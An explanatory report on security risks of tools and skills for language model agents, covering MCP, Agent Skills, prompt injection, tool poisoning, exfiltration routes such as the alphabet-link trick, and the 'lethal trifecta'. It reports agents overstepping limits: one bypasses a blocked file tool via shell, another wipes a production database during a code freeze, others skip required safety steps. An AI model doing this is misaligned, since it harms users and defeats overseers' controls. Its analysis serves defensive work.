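# Attack surfaces of tools and skills for language model agents

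## What does an agent load and run when it is given a tool or a skill?

A language model produces text, so by itself it can describe an action, such as sending an email or deleting a file, but cannot carry it out. A language model agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, receives their results and continues until the task ends. A separate program, the client, runs the model, shows it what it can call, and carries out the calls it makes. OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, which write and edit software on a user's computer, are clients.

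People extend agents mainly with tools and skills. A tool definition gives the model the name, description and parameters of one action it can call. A skill packages a multi-step workflow in natural language, code or both, usually as a folder of files. Anyone can write either one, so text and code from strangers can end up inside a program with access to the user's files and accounts. An agent's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can put something in or get something out, and each added tool or skill can enlarge it.

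Both formats are recent. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard by which servers offer tools and data to clients, in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*), and the specification is dated 5 November of that year (Model Context Protocol, 2024). Anthropic introduced Agent Skills on 16 October 2025 in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the new specification "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified". Its homepage already listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among the adopters, and OpenAI added skills to the Codex documentation within two days of the standard's publication. By then the MCP specification had moved to the Agentic AI Foundation. The MCP version of 28 July 2026 removes the opening handshake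 and the session, so each request is independent. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main developer kits.

### The agent loop and the context window

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is an engineer's account of the loop inside Codex CLI. The client assembles a prompt, the text the model will work from, and sends it to the model. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running `ls` to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a request, the client executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns an answer. A single user message can lead to hundreds of calls.

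Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that a model can use in one pass. Codex resends the whole conversation at each step, and each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one. A sentence from the third tool result is therefore still in the prompt at the thirtieth, unless the client has compacted the conversation by replacing it with a shorter substitute.

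In OpenAI's interface, the prompt begins with the system message, the tool definitions and the client's instructions, followed by the conversation. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. System ranks highest, then developer, user and assistant. The tool definitions are in one list. In Bolin's example, that list contains Codex's own shell tool, which can run commands on the user's machine, and a weather tool from an MCP server that the user has configured, both in the same format.

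### One tool, from listing to result

Suppose a user connects a client to a weather server, as in the example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*. The client sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its tool definitions. The specification allows this list to change over time and to depend on the requester's permissions. Here it contains one tool, named `get_weather` and described as "Get current weather information for a location". Its schema requires one parameter, `location`, which is a city name or zip code. The client puts the definition into the prompt.

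The user now asks about the weather in New York. The model writes a short structured request that consists of the name `get_weather` and the argument `"location": "New York"`, and its part in the call ends there. "The model never runs anything on its own," in the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*. The client reads the request and sends the server a `tools/call` message with the same name and argument. The server runs its code and returns a line of text: 72°F, partly cloudy. The client appends that text to the conversation and queries the model once more, and the model writes the user a reply. (Some tools run elsewhere. For web search and a few others, Anthropic executes the calls on its own machines, and the developer's application usually sees them only afterwards.)

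The model receives a tool's definition and result but not its code, and no step in the exchange checks the definition against what the server does. The tool's description is free text from whoever runs the server, so an attacker can put instructions in it, an attack known as tool poisoning. The server also controls the result, which can contain text, images, audio or links to further material. It can also interrupt a call to ask the user for information, such as a GitHub username.

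The Model Context Protocol relies heavily on a person to guard against misuse. Its 2024 specification advised that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, and the July 2026 version keeps the advice almost word for word. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement, so a client that executes every call without asking can still conform.

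### One skill, from folder to context window

A skill, as Agent Skills defines it, is a folder that contains a file named SKILL.md. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents, templates and anything else the author cares to add. The worked example in Anthropic's *Agent Skills* handles PDF files:

```
pdf-processing/
├── SKILL.md          main instructions
├── FORMS.md          guide to filling in forms
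├── REFERENCE.md      detailed reference
└── scripts/
    └── fill_form.py  utility script
```

SKILL.md opens with a short header that gives the skill's name and a description of at most 1,024 characters. The instructions follow as ordinary text. The client loads the skill into the context window in stages, a scheme called progressive disclosure.

| Stage | What enters the context window | When | Approximate cost |
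|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Name and description | At startup, for every available skill | 50 to 100 tokens per skill |
| Activation | The instructions in SKILL.md | When a task matches the description | Under 5,000 tokens |
| Execution | Reference files that the model opens, and the output of scripts that it runs | As the task requires | Nothing until use, then the length of the file or output |

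The lower figure for discovery comes from the Agent Skills guide for client developers. Anthropic gives about 100 tokens per skill, so a client with 20 skills starts with about 2,000 tokens of names and descriptions. Loading all 20 sets of instructions at the 5,000-token ceiling would take 100,000 tokens.

In Anthropic's example, the user asks the agent to extract the text from a PDF and summarise it. The system prompt already contains a line describing the `pdf-processing` skill, which matches the request. The model runs a shell command to print SKILL.md, and the command's output puts the instructions in the context window. The instructions refer to FORMS.md for work on forms. This task involves no form, so the model extracts the text without opening that file. If the task had involved a form, the model would also have read FORMS.md and could have run `fill_form.py`.

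When the model runs a script in this way, the code stays on disk and only the output enters the context window. This saves tokens and makes the work more repeatable, since a script performs the same steps each time. It also means that an agent can run a program the model has never read because of one line in SKILL.md.

The guide for client developers also makes two recommendations that make skills more effective but somewhat less safe. It recommends that clients exempt skill instructions from compaction, because an agent that loses them halfway through a task performs worse without any visible error. It also recommends that clients let the model read files in a skill's folder without asking the user each time. As a result, a hostile instruction inside a skill stays in the context window for the whole session, and the model can open the files it refers to without asking the user.

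### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is text from an outsider that the model treats as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

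SQL injection is an older form of the same problem. An attacker types database commands into the name field of a web form, for example, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat the visitor's input as a value and never as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives a single stream of tokens and predicts the next one. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, and that designers should concentrate on limiting what a model can do when an injection succeeds. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) draws a similar contrast with data execution prevention, in which an operating system separates the memory that programs write to from the memory that holds runnable code. The paper includes skill descriptions among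 the texts that a model can wrongly treat as instructions.

Model developers try to supply the missing division by giving text roles and training models to favour the higher-ranking ones. According to the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), this training reduces injection without eliminating it, and researchers have tested it mainly on models outside deployed agents. It may fall short partly because of how models represent roles. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate which role the model assigns to each token. They trained the probes on identical passages under different role labels, so that the probes could learn only from the labels.

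Ye and colleagues then ran the probes on a conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning under the correct labels and 83% with no labels. It still scored 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's, so the style of the text outweighed the label. This is one short conversation and one fairly small model, though they report the same pattern in others. The probes' measure of role confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most.

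*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) disputes the usual picture of prompt injection as instructions embedded in data. An agent on a long task deals with many people, data sources and tools, and some of what they send will be a legitimate reason to act. The paper tests this with 8,400 emails in two variants, which share a professional body and differ only in one clause that either asserts authority or is neutral. Neither variant contains stock attack phrases. Prompt Guard 2, Meta's classifier for detecting injections, scored 0.59 at telling the variants apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

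Skills strengthen this objection considerably. In the simplest clients, the model opens SKILL.md with its ordinary file-reading tool, so the skill's instructions arrive as a tool result. The model is supposed to treat tool results as information, never as commands, but a skill is useless unless the model follows it. A client that supports skills this way therefore cannot just tell the model to ignore every instruction in a tool result. It needs a way to decide which instructions the model should follow. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as two tasks, finding new instructions in the data and then judging whether to follow them, and leaves open whether a clean separation is possible.

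### Who can write what the model reads

A trust boundary separates parties that deserve different levels of trust, and a secure system checks any text or control that crosses it. An agent's context window contains text from several parties.

| Text in the context window | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| System message and base instructions | The model provider and the client's developer |
| Messages and personal settings | The user |
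| Definition of a built-in tool | The client's developer or the model provider |
| Definition of an MCP tool | Whoever runs the tool server |
| Result of an MCP tool | Whoever runs the tool server, and any outsider whose text the tool retrieves |
| Skill description, instructions and reference files | The skill author |
| Output of a skill's script | The skill author, and any outsider whose data the script reads |

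A text's position in the prompt is a poor guide to who wrote it. Anthropic's clients put the description of every installed skill in the system prompt, which outranks the user's messages. A description written by a stranger can therefore be in the most privileged part of the context window before the user has typed anything.

A skill can also expose an agent to attack when its author is honest. Anthropic warns that a skill that fetches web pages may bring back malicious instructions, and that a trustworthy skill can become unsafe when something it depends on changes. Many clients also look for skills inside the project folder, so a user who downloads an open-source project may receive its skills along with the code, without installing them separately. By convention, a project's skill overrides a user's skill with the same name. The Agent Skills guide suggests that clients load project skills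 only after the user has marked the folder as trusted, but leaves the decision to each client.

The client enforces some boundaries outside the text by restricting what a program can do. Codex runs its shell tool in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers run outside it and must enforce their own limits.

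## How does a tool definition differ from a packaged workflow?

A tool definition describes an action an agent can take, while a skill describes when to act, in what order, and what to do if a step fails. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the procedural gap. A search tool's definition does not cover when a search is worth making, and a code interpreter's does not cover how to check its output. Without a skill, the model has to work these things out again on every task. Some skills hardly use tools. A checklist for reviewing documents, for example, is a skill because it gives the model a procedure to follow.

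### Two formal definitions

*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). Let O be the observations an agent can receive, G its possible goals, H the history of what it has seen and done, A the actions it can take, and Σ the library of skills it can use.

- C is the applicability condition, C: O × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 if the skill suits the current observation and goal.
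- π is the policy, π: O × H → A ∪ Σ. It picks the next step, which is either a single action or another skill.
- T is the termination condition, T: O × H × G → {0, 1}. It returns 1 when the skill has finished, whether or not it succeeded.
- R is the interface: a name, parameters and return values.

Jiang and colleagues justify each of the four parts by what a skill would lack without it. Without C, a skill cannot select itself. Without T, the caller has no signal to resume. Without R, no program can call the skill, and without the policy, π, only a label remains. The policy can be text, code, a trained controller or a mixture. C, π and T come from long-standing reinforcement learning research on reusable sub-behaviours called options, and Jiang and colleagues add R. On this account, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it.

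Badhe and Tiwari (2026) wanted to test attacks on 327 real skills. Their paper, *Agent Skill Security*, defines a skill as S = (M, W, P, T, V), which lists what a defender would need to inspect. M is the metadata that describes the skill, W is the workflow, P is the permissions it needs, T is the tools it calls (not termination, as above), and V is its origin and version. They include M because agents choose between skills almost entirely by their descriptions, without observing what the skills do, and V because a skill can change after people have come to trust it.

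The table compares both definitions with an MCP tool definition and with the SKILL.md format.

| Component | Bare MCP tool | Skill in the SKILL.md format |
|---|---|---|
| M, metadata | Name and description | Name and description |
| C, when it applies | No separate field, though the description may hint at it | The description, as free text |
| π or W, the workflow | None | The instructions and any scripts |
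| T, termination | None needed, since the call ends when the result arrives | No field; the author may describe it in the instructions |
| R, interface | Name, input schema and sometimes an output schema | Name only |
| P, permissions | Not in the definition; the client sets them for each tool | An optional, experimental field |
| T, tools called | Only itself | Whatever the instructions mention |
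| V, origin and version | Not in the definition; the server reports its own software version | Optional free text |

A bare tool has a complete interface and no workflow, whereas skills in the common format have a workflow but almost no interface. These skills don't fully meet either formal definition. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and a description in the header, so a skill has no typed parameters for a program to check and no formal point at which its influence over the model ends.

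### One report, built from tools and then as a skill

Suppose a sales team wants a one-page report every Monday. Their agent has three tools: `query_sales` reads the sales database, `write_document` saves a document, and `send_email` sends it. A manager asks the agent to compare last week's sales in each region with the week before and to email the result to five regional managers, whose addresses she types in. The model queries the database twice, adds up the figures, writes the page and sends it. No instruction covers refunds, so the model may subtract them one week and ignore them the next.

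To make the report consistent, a colleague downloads a skill and adapts it:

```
weekly-sales-report/
├── SKILL.md            when to run, the steps, the rule on refunds
├── references/
│   └── recipients.md   names and addresses of the managers
├── scripts/
│   └── totals.py       adds up sales by region
└── assets/
    └── template.md     headings and standard wording
```

The manager now types "do the weekly report". The model matches the request to the skill's description and reads SKILL.md. The model then calls `query_sales` twice, runs `totals.py`, fills in the template and emails the page to everyone in `recipients.md`. It uses the same three tools as before, plus the client's own tools for reading files and running commands.

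| Where an attacker could write | What could go wrong | Three tools | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three tool definitions | The model adds a step that nobody requested | Yes | Yes |
| General instructions from the tool servers | The same | Yes | Yes |
| Sales records, such as a customer's note on an order | The model takes the note for an instruction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses from the document and email servers | The model takes a further action after saving or sending | Yes | Yes |
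| The skill's name and description | The skill runs when it should not | No | Yes |
| The steps in SKILL.md | The report includes data that nobody asked for | No | Yes |
| `recipients.md` | The report goes to an outsider every week | No | Yes |
| `template.md` | Every report contains a false statement or a harmful link | No | Yes |
| `totals.py`, and any software it downloads | Anything the script has permission to do | No | Yes |

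The skill adds five places to attack and removes none. It also takes decisions away from the manager, who used to type the addresses herself. They are now in a file she may never open, and an attacker can add a line to it without using code or suspicious wording.

In return, the team gets a more reliable report. Jiang and colleagues cite the SkillsBench benchmark, in which human-curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills that agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3.

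### Checking, approving and updating

A program can check part of a tool definition before anyone uses it. If the schema for `query_sales` limits `region` to four values, the client can reject a call with a fifth. Schemas check the form of an argument, though, so an attacker's email address passes the same check as a manager's. The free text around the schema is harder to verify. The Model Context Protocol also lets a server attach annotations, short statements about how a tool behaves. Its November 2025 version requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

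Skills are easier to read than tools but harder to verify. A team can open every file in the `weekly-sales-report` folder, but it usually cannot see the code on someone else's tool server. However, the skill specification does not restrict the format of the instructions, and the official validator checks only the header and the naming rules. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that no mechanism compares a skill's instructions with its description. Such a check would need a far more precise statement of the skill's purpose than a one-paragraph description. Even a careful reader cannot foresee everything a model will do with the instructions, because that depends on what users later ask for.

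Approval for a tool can apply to a single call. If the client lets the user deny each call, as MCP recommends, the manager sees the recipients before each email is sent. Li and colleagues argue that a single approval at installation covers everything a skill later directs the agent to do. A client can still prompt the user about each call the skill leads to, so in practice the difference depends on the client.

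The experimental `allowed-tools` field complicates this. The specification describes the listed tools as "pre-approved to run", which could let a skill's author bypass the permission prompts that protect the user. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field when it authorises tool use. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read the field, so the same skill runs there with whatever tools the application grants.

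Tools can change without the user's involvement. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, clients can subscribe to notices that a server's tool list has changed. Each list also includes a `ttlMs` value, which, according to Model Context Protocol, indicates how long a client can reuse its copy before fetching a new one. Both mechanisms keep the client's list current without prompting the user to review changes. If the operator changes the server's code but not the definition, the list stays the same.

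Noma Security, a security vendor, considers skills the safer format here. According to Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution*, Noma reasons that skills are usually static files that someone must update by hand, while a client configured to use the "latest" version of an MCP server fetches new code every time the agent loads. Skills lose this advantage if someone alters the local copy. Li and colleagues note that approval attaches to a skill's identity, not to a particular version of its content, so a modified skill keeps the original's approval.

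### What a log of tool calls can show

Noma mainly argues that organisations can observe tools but not the influence of skills. Defenders can record the arguments and response of an MCP tool call. They can also record that an agent loaded a skill, but they cannot trace a later deletion or message to the instruction that caused it. Security Boulevard's *The Half of Agent Security You're Not Governing* (2026), which reports the argument in detail, calls MCP connections the more auditable half of the attack surface. Noma found similar capabilities in both halves. It examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills and, using its own categories, classed 60% of the servers and 57% of the skills as able to change state or data.

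Noma is right about causes but underestimates how much defenders can see. A skill can affect a file or an account only by leading the agent to make a call or run a script, and the client can log both. If someone adds an outsider to `recipients.md`, the logged email has six recipients instead of five. An investigator can find the leak by comparing that list with the staff directory, then search the skill's files for the sixth address, without needing to know how the model reasoned.

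Tracing is much harder when several texts could have caused the same call. Suppose SKILL.md contains an ambiguous line about sharing results, and a customer asks for a copy of the report in an order note. The log records that the model read both before it sent the email, but not which one it followed. The same problem arises with tools alone. If a hostile tool definition causes the model to misuse `send_email`, the log records an ordinary call to `send_email`. Noma describes MCP servers as deterministic, and their code may be, but a language model determines when to call them and with what arguments.

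The client's log also doesn't show everything a script does. When the agent runs `totals.py`, the log contains one command and its output. If the script sent the sales figures to another computer, the evidence would be in operating system or network records. Calls to a remote tool server have the same limitation, since the client can record what it sent and received but not what the server did with the data.

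Some harm involves no unusual action. If SKILL.md tells the model to leave out returned goods, the report will overstate sales, yet every call will look normal. Similarly, a hostile code-review checklist could lead an agent to approve a dangerous change. These cases support Noma's argument best, because the damage is in what the model writes, and a monitor that looks for suspicious calls will miss it.

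Better tracing would help with part of this. The July 2026 version of MCP documents how to pass identifiers from OpenTelemetry, an open standard for following a request through several programs. An investigator could use them to connect an agent's call to what happened on the servers behind it, if those servers also keep records. The identifiers do not link a call to the sentence that prompted it. To estimate a sentence's influence, a team can run the same task many times with and without it and compare the results. This shows what the sentence tends to cause, but it cannot establish what happened in a particular past incident.

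### Cases that blur the line

A tool that runs arbitrary code fits the formal definition of a tool, since it performs one operation and may have just one parameter, the code to run. But its schema accepts any program, so it places almost no limit on what the tool can do, and most of the advantages of a narrow interface are lost. The model can write a whole workflow into the argument. In March 2026, Model Context Protocol warned that an agent with unrestrained shell access could leak data after a single injected instruction, whether the shell tool came from an MCP server or was part of the client. It also said that because users routinely combine tools from several servers, the risk is a property of the whole session rather than of any one server. Noma found arbitrary code execution in one in four popular MCP servers.

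MCP servers can also supply text that resembles a skill, such as prompts and server instructions. A prompt is a ready-made template that the client can insert into the conversation. Jiang and colleagues consider prompt templates less than skills because they lack applicability and termination conditions. The Model Context Protocol defines server instructions as optional natural-language guidance for models on how to use the server effectively. A user who connects a server for its tools may therefore also receive a workflow.

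These instructions can change what a model does. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol published a small test of instructions for GitHub's MCP server that set out a workflow for pull requests (proposed changes to a software project). GPT-5-Mini followed the workflow in 8 of 10 sessions with the instructions and 2 of 10 without them. Claude Sonnet 4 followed it in 9 of 10 sessions with them and 10 of 10 without, so it evidently didn't need them. Ten sessions per condition is very few, but the GPT-5-Mini result suggests that text from a tool server can steer a multi-step task much as a skill would.

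Instruction files in a software project, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, carry standing instructions from one session to the next. The client loads them at startup. In Jiang and colleagues' terms, they contain a policy but no applicability condition, because they always apply, and no termination condition, because they never finish. They also lack an interface through which the model can call them. An attacker who can edit one of these files therefore does not need to get the model to select it, whereas the author of a hostile skill does.

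Since 13 September 2026, MCP has had an official extension for delivering skills through tool servers. The server offers each file in the skill's folder as a read-only resource, at an address such as `skill://my-skill/SKILL.md`. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the protocol needs no special handling for skills, because it treats the files like any other resource. The software company Arcade compares this to shipping a product with its instruction manual, and notes that support is optional for both servers and clients. The extension weakens Noma's point about static files, because resources carry the same `ttlMs` value as tool lists. A client that fetches a fresh copy when the time runs out could receive new instructions without anyone reinstalling the skill.

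Other packages combine both formats from the start. The Model Context Protocol's working group on skills describes installable bundles that contain skills, servers, subagents (further agents that carry out parts of a task) and configuration, and leaves their design to a broader packaging effort. People often call such bundles plugins, but they differ from the ChatGPT plugins that OpenAI offered from 2023 until April 2024. Those ran on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in a typed manifest, and went through a mandatory review before publication. On all four security properties that a specification can settle, Li and colleagues rate the old plugins as "mitigated" and Agent Skills as "exposed" or "critically exposed". The ratings are their own judgements, though they publish the criteria. Someone who installs a modern bundle accepts tool definitions, server code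 and workflow instructions in one step, so a reviewer has to examine all three and how they work together.

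## What do planning instructions, file access and network access add to the risk?

Tools and skills can give an agent a written plan, file access and network access. A plan influences which calls the agent makes. File access gives an attacker data to steal and a place to leave changes that outlast the session. Network access exposes the agent to text from strangers and allows data to be sent out. Each can do harm by itself, but theft usually requires private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

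### Planning instructions

An attacker can change the plan of an agent without skills only if a prompt injection succeeds during the task. Changing the plan through a skill is much easier. According to *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections* (2025), models typically interpret every line of a skill as an instruction, whereas an attacker who hides a command in an email or web page may have to reword it many times. A hostile or careless author also only has to write a line once for it to apply every time someone uses the skill.

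A planning instruction can add risk without mentioning anything dangerous, because it can affect which tool the model picks, what arguments it passes, what it checks and when it stops. For example, an instruction to email a report before checking its totals uses only permitted tools, but the model would catch an error only after sending the report.

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, studied the harm skills can do without an attacker. They ran each task with the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), client, files and automatic test, and changed only the skill. If the agent failed with one skill but passed with no skill, or with another skill on the same subject, they attributed the failure to the first skill. They also counted successful runs that used more tokens and more time than the comparison run, with at least one of the two more than doubled. The tasks came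 from SkillsBench and a second benchmark of software tasks. They added skills from two public sites, so that each task had up to six alternative skills.

Removing duplicates and unclear cases left 307 cases, of which 125 were failures and 182 were costly successes.

| What went wrong | Failures | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got a required element wrong | 46 | It gave net exports as a fraction of GDP, not a percentage, so the values were 100 times too small |
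| The agent left out a required element | 36 | The skill's example had no setting for the model, so the agent's program had none either |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 | It followed the project's usual layout and ignored the path in the task |
| The agent worked in the wrong software environment | 13 | It tested against a newly installed library, while the automatic test used the project's own copy |
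| The agent never finished | 4 | The skill prescribed too much preparation |
| The skill did not suit the task | 2 | The agent applied a guide for building applications to the upkeep of a library |

Nearly all of these skills were on topic. The model treated their examples and defaults as requirements of the task, and a hostile author could exploit this tendency. In 114 of the 182 costly successes, the skill added unnecessary work, most often repeated testing.

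Dong and colleagues looked specifically for failures, so these figures are not failure rates. In 87 of the 125 failures, one skill did worse than another, which doesn't show that the agent would have done better with no skill. In SkillsBench, curated skills lowered the pass rate on 16 of 84 tasks, which gives a rough idea of how often skills make results worse.

Procedures often include safety steps, such as backing up a file before editing it. If nothing outside the model enforces a step, the model can skip it when something goes wrong. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making the safety step fail. An attacker could cause the same failure without touching the prompt or the skill, for example by using up a request allowance that the agent's scanning service shares with other programs.

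Ma and colleagues gave seven models 12 tasks that involved editing files, uploading files or querying a database. Each task required a protection, such as a backup, a scan or an access check. Some runs had no faults, some had random faults, and some had faults aimed at the protection. They judged the results from the actual files, uploads and queries, not from what the agents reported. Of 756 runs, 747 ended normally.

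| Condition | Runs that ended normally | Runs with any loss of protection | Runs that lost protection after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random fault | 247 | 37.2% | 9 (3.6%) |
| Fault aimed at the protection | 249 | 49.4% | 41 (16.5%) |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task, so a test of the final result would have missed the problem. Agents ran into targeted faults more often than random ones, which explains part of the gap between the two. The first row is arguably more worrying, because a third of the runs lacked the required protection when nothing had failed. The models differed widely, with DeepSeek Flash keeping the protection in all 36 of its targeted runs and GPT-4.1 mini skipping it from the start in 25 of 36. Five of the seven models belong to series released in 2024 or 2025, so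 newer models may do better.

In a follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs, the agent went ahead unprotected in 68 runs after receiving a genuine, signed result showing that the protection was missing. Ma and colleagues then put the check in a program outside the model, which tested the conditions immediately before each sensitive action. Of 864 runs, 576 used this program, and all 97 losses of protection occurred in the others. They point out that a correctly placed check should produce this result. Blocking also left many tasks unfinished. When the protection service failed, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, and 21 of 33 when the program also suggested safe alternatives.

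### File access

Read access exposes whatever secrets are on the computer. Developers often keep passwords and access keys in a file called `.env`, and a client's `mcp.json` file may contain the keys to its tool servers. Once the model has read such a file, the secret is in the context window, and later tool calls can include it.

An agent may get around a limit on one tool by using another. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a November 2025 case in Antigravity, Google's coding program. Its file tools could not open files on the project's ignore list, including `.env`. After reading a web page with hidden instructions, the model tried those tools, found they were blocked, and used a shell command instead, which had no such limit.

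An agent with write access can do damage even if no data leaves the computer, for example by deleting things by mistake. According to Help Net Security, Replit's coding agent did this when it wiped a production database with more than 1,200 executive records during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to make changes.

An agent can also change files in ways that take effect later. If it alters a test script, the next developer to run the tests executes the new code, perhaps outside the agent's sandbox and with wider permissions. If it alters AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, the change carries over into later sessions. Li and colleagues note that an agent cannot tell an entry the user wrote from one a skill inserted. Deleting a hostile skill does not undo its effects, so the user has to check every file the agent could have changed.

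Configuration files are especially sensitive. Li and colleagues cite CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code that Check Point Research documented. A setting in the project's configuration determines where the client sends its requests to the model. An attacker who changed it could receive all of those requests, including the user's authentication tokens. The agent would not need a tool for sending data, because the client would send it during normal use.

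### Network access

A tool that fetches web pages, emails or public comments exposes the agent to prompt injection by strangers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks for recent social media posts about a conference. One post contains instructions for any AI assistant that reads it. The agent follows them, using a second tool to read a local file of access keys and a third to email the contents to the attacker.

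All three tools are legitimate and work as intended, and the attacker does not need to know in advance what the user has installed. Zhao and colleagues examined 12,230 tools on 1,360 MCP servers and judged that 8.7% of the tools, spread across 27.2% of the servers, could be used in such an attack.

An agent can leak data without an email tool. A web address can contain data, so loading an image or following a link can pass information to whoever runs the site. Even a message to the user can leak data. In May 2026, Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening such an email triggered requests that could give an attacker links to the user's files.

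Fetching and sending are therefore hard to separate. Anthropic tried to separate them in Claude's tool for reading web pages by letting it open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched. Ayush Paul exploited the last of these with a site that had a link for each letter of the alphabet and asked the model to spell out the user's name by following the links. The order in which the model opened the pages revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

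### The lethal trifecta

Willison argues that if an agent reads untrusted content, can access private data and can communicate with the outside world, an attacker can use prompt injection to make it collect the data and send it out. He lists more than a dozen products with this flaw and says the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out. No vendor can make that fix when users combine tools from different sources themselves.

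A single MCP server can take untrusted input, read sensitive data and send that data out. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues that anyone could file, read private projects, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read. Help Net Security reports that Noma Security, the vendor behind the comparison of tools and skills above, found that half of the MCP servers able to communicate externally also had access to sensitive data and took untrusted input.

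More often, the parts of an attack come from different places. Model Context Protocol gives the example of a tool called `search_emails`, whose risk depends on what else the agent can use. It also cites a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server that only supplied the text, and a tool for running code.

*Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) reports a similar test with two harmless skills, one that read outside content and one that sent email. A phishing email asked for a compilation of audit-related messages, and the user had told the agent to handle whatever was needed. The agent sent the messages to the attacker. When the sending skill was removed, the agent leaked nothing in response to the same request and phishing email.

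The number of possible combinations is the number of private sources times the number of untrusted sources times the number of outward channels. For example, a customer service agent has 12 combinations if it can read two private sources (a customer database and a folder of contracts), receives text from strangers through three sources (emails, uploaded documents and order notes), and has two outward channels (email and web requests).

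| Setup | Private sources | Untrusted sources | Outward channels | Complete combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Without order notes | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Without web requests | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Without web requests or outgoing email | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All connected, plus a tool that posts to a public forum | 2 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

An attacker needs only one combination, so going from 12 to 6 does not halve the risk. The important step is getting to zero, which depends on a complete list. The alphabet attack showed that a tool that fetches web pages belongs in two columns.

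The count should also cover data that moves between steps. In an example from *G-CARB* (2026), an agent reads a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and later emails the note to an outsider. The email looks harmless unless someone traces the note back to the certificate. If the agent wrote the note in one session and sent it in another, a count for the second session alone could miss the private source.

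The count also cannot be used to predict whether a model will cooperate. *When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined all 211,575 possible pairs of 651 skills that had each passed a capability check. The scanner flagged 22.25% of the pairs because the two skills together had a risky set of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data. A human review of 200 flagged cases suggested that only 18.2% of the scanner's hits were real risks.

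When asked directly to download and run a program, Claude Haiku 4.5 at least started the download in all 39 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate control, models complied most often when no skills were installed, in 17 of 18 trials. Installed skills affect what an agent can do, but much depends on whether the model complies.

Willison holds that the only reliable defence is to remove one of the trifecta's three parts, usually the agent's ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, available since June 2026, takes this approach and limits outbound requests, though OpenAI says an injection can still make an answer wrong.

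Anthropic has published evidence that models can resist these attacks with all three parts in place. It commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in auto mode, in which the client screens the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. None of 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

Willison wants independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he doubts auto mode could stop, in which the agent follows a software package's instructions to run a helper program before the tests, and the helper steals the data. Zero successes in 720 attempts is impressive, but it doesn't guarantee safety. Even if the attempts had been independent, the true success rate could still be about 0.4%, and an attacker can try many times.

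### ContextCrush

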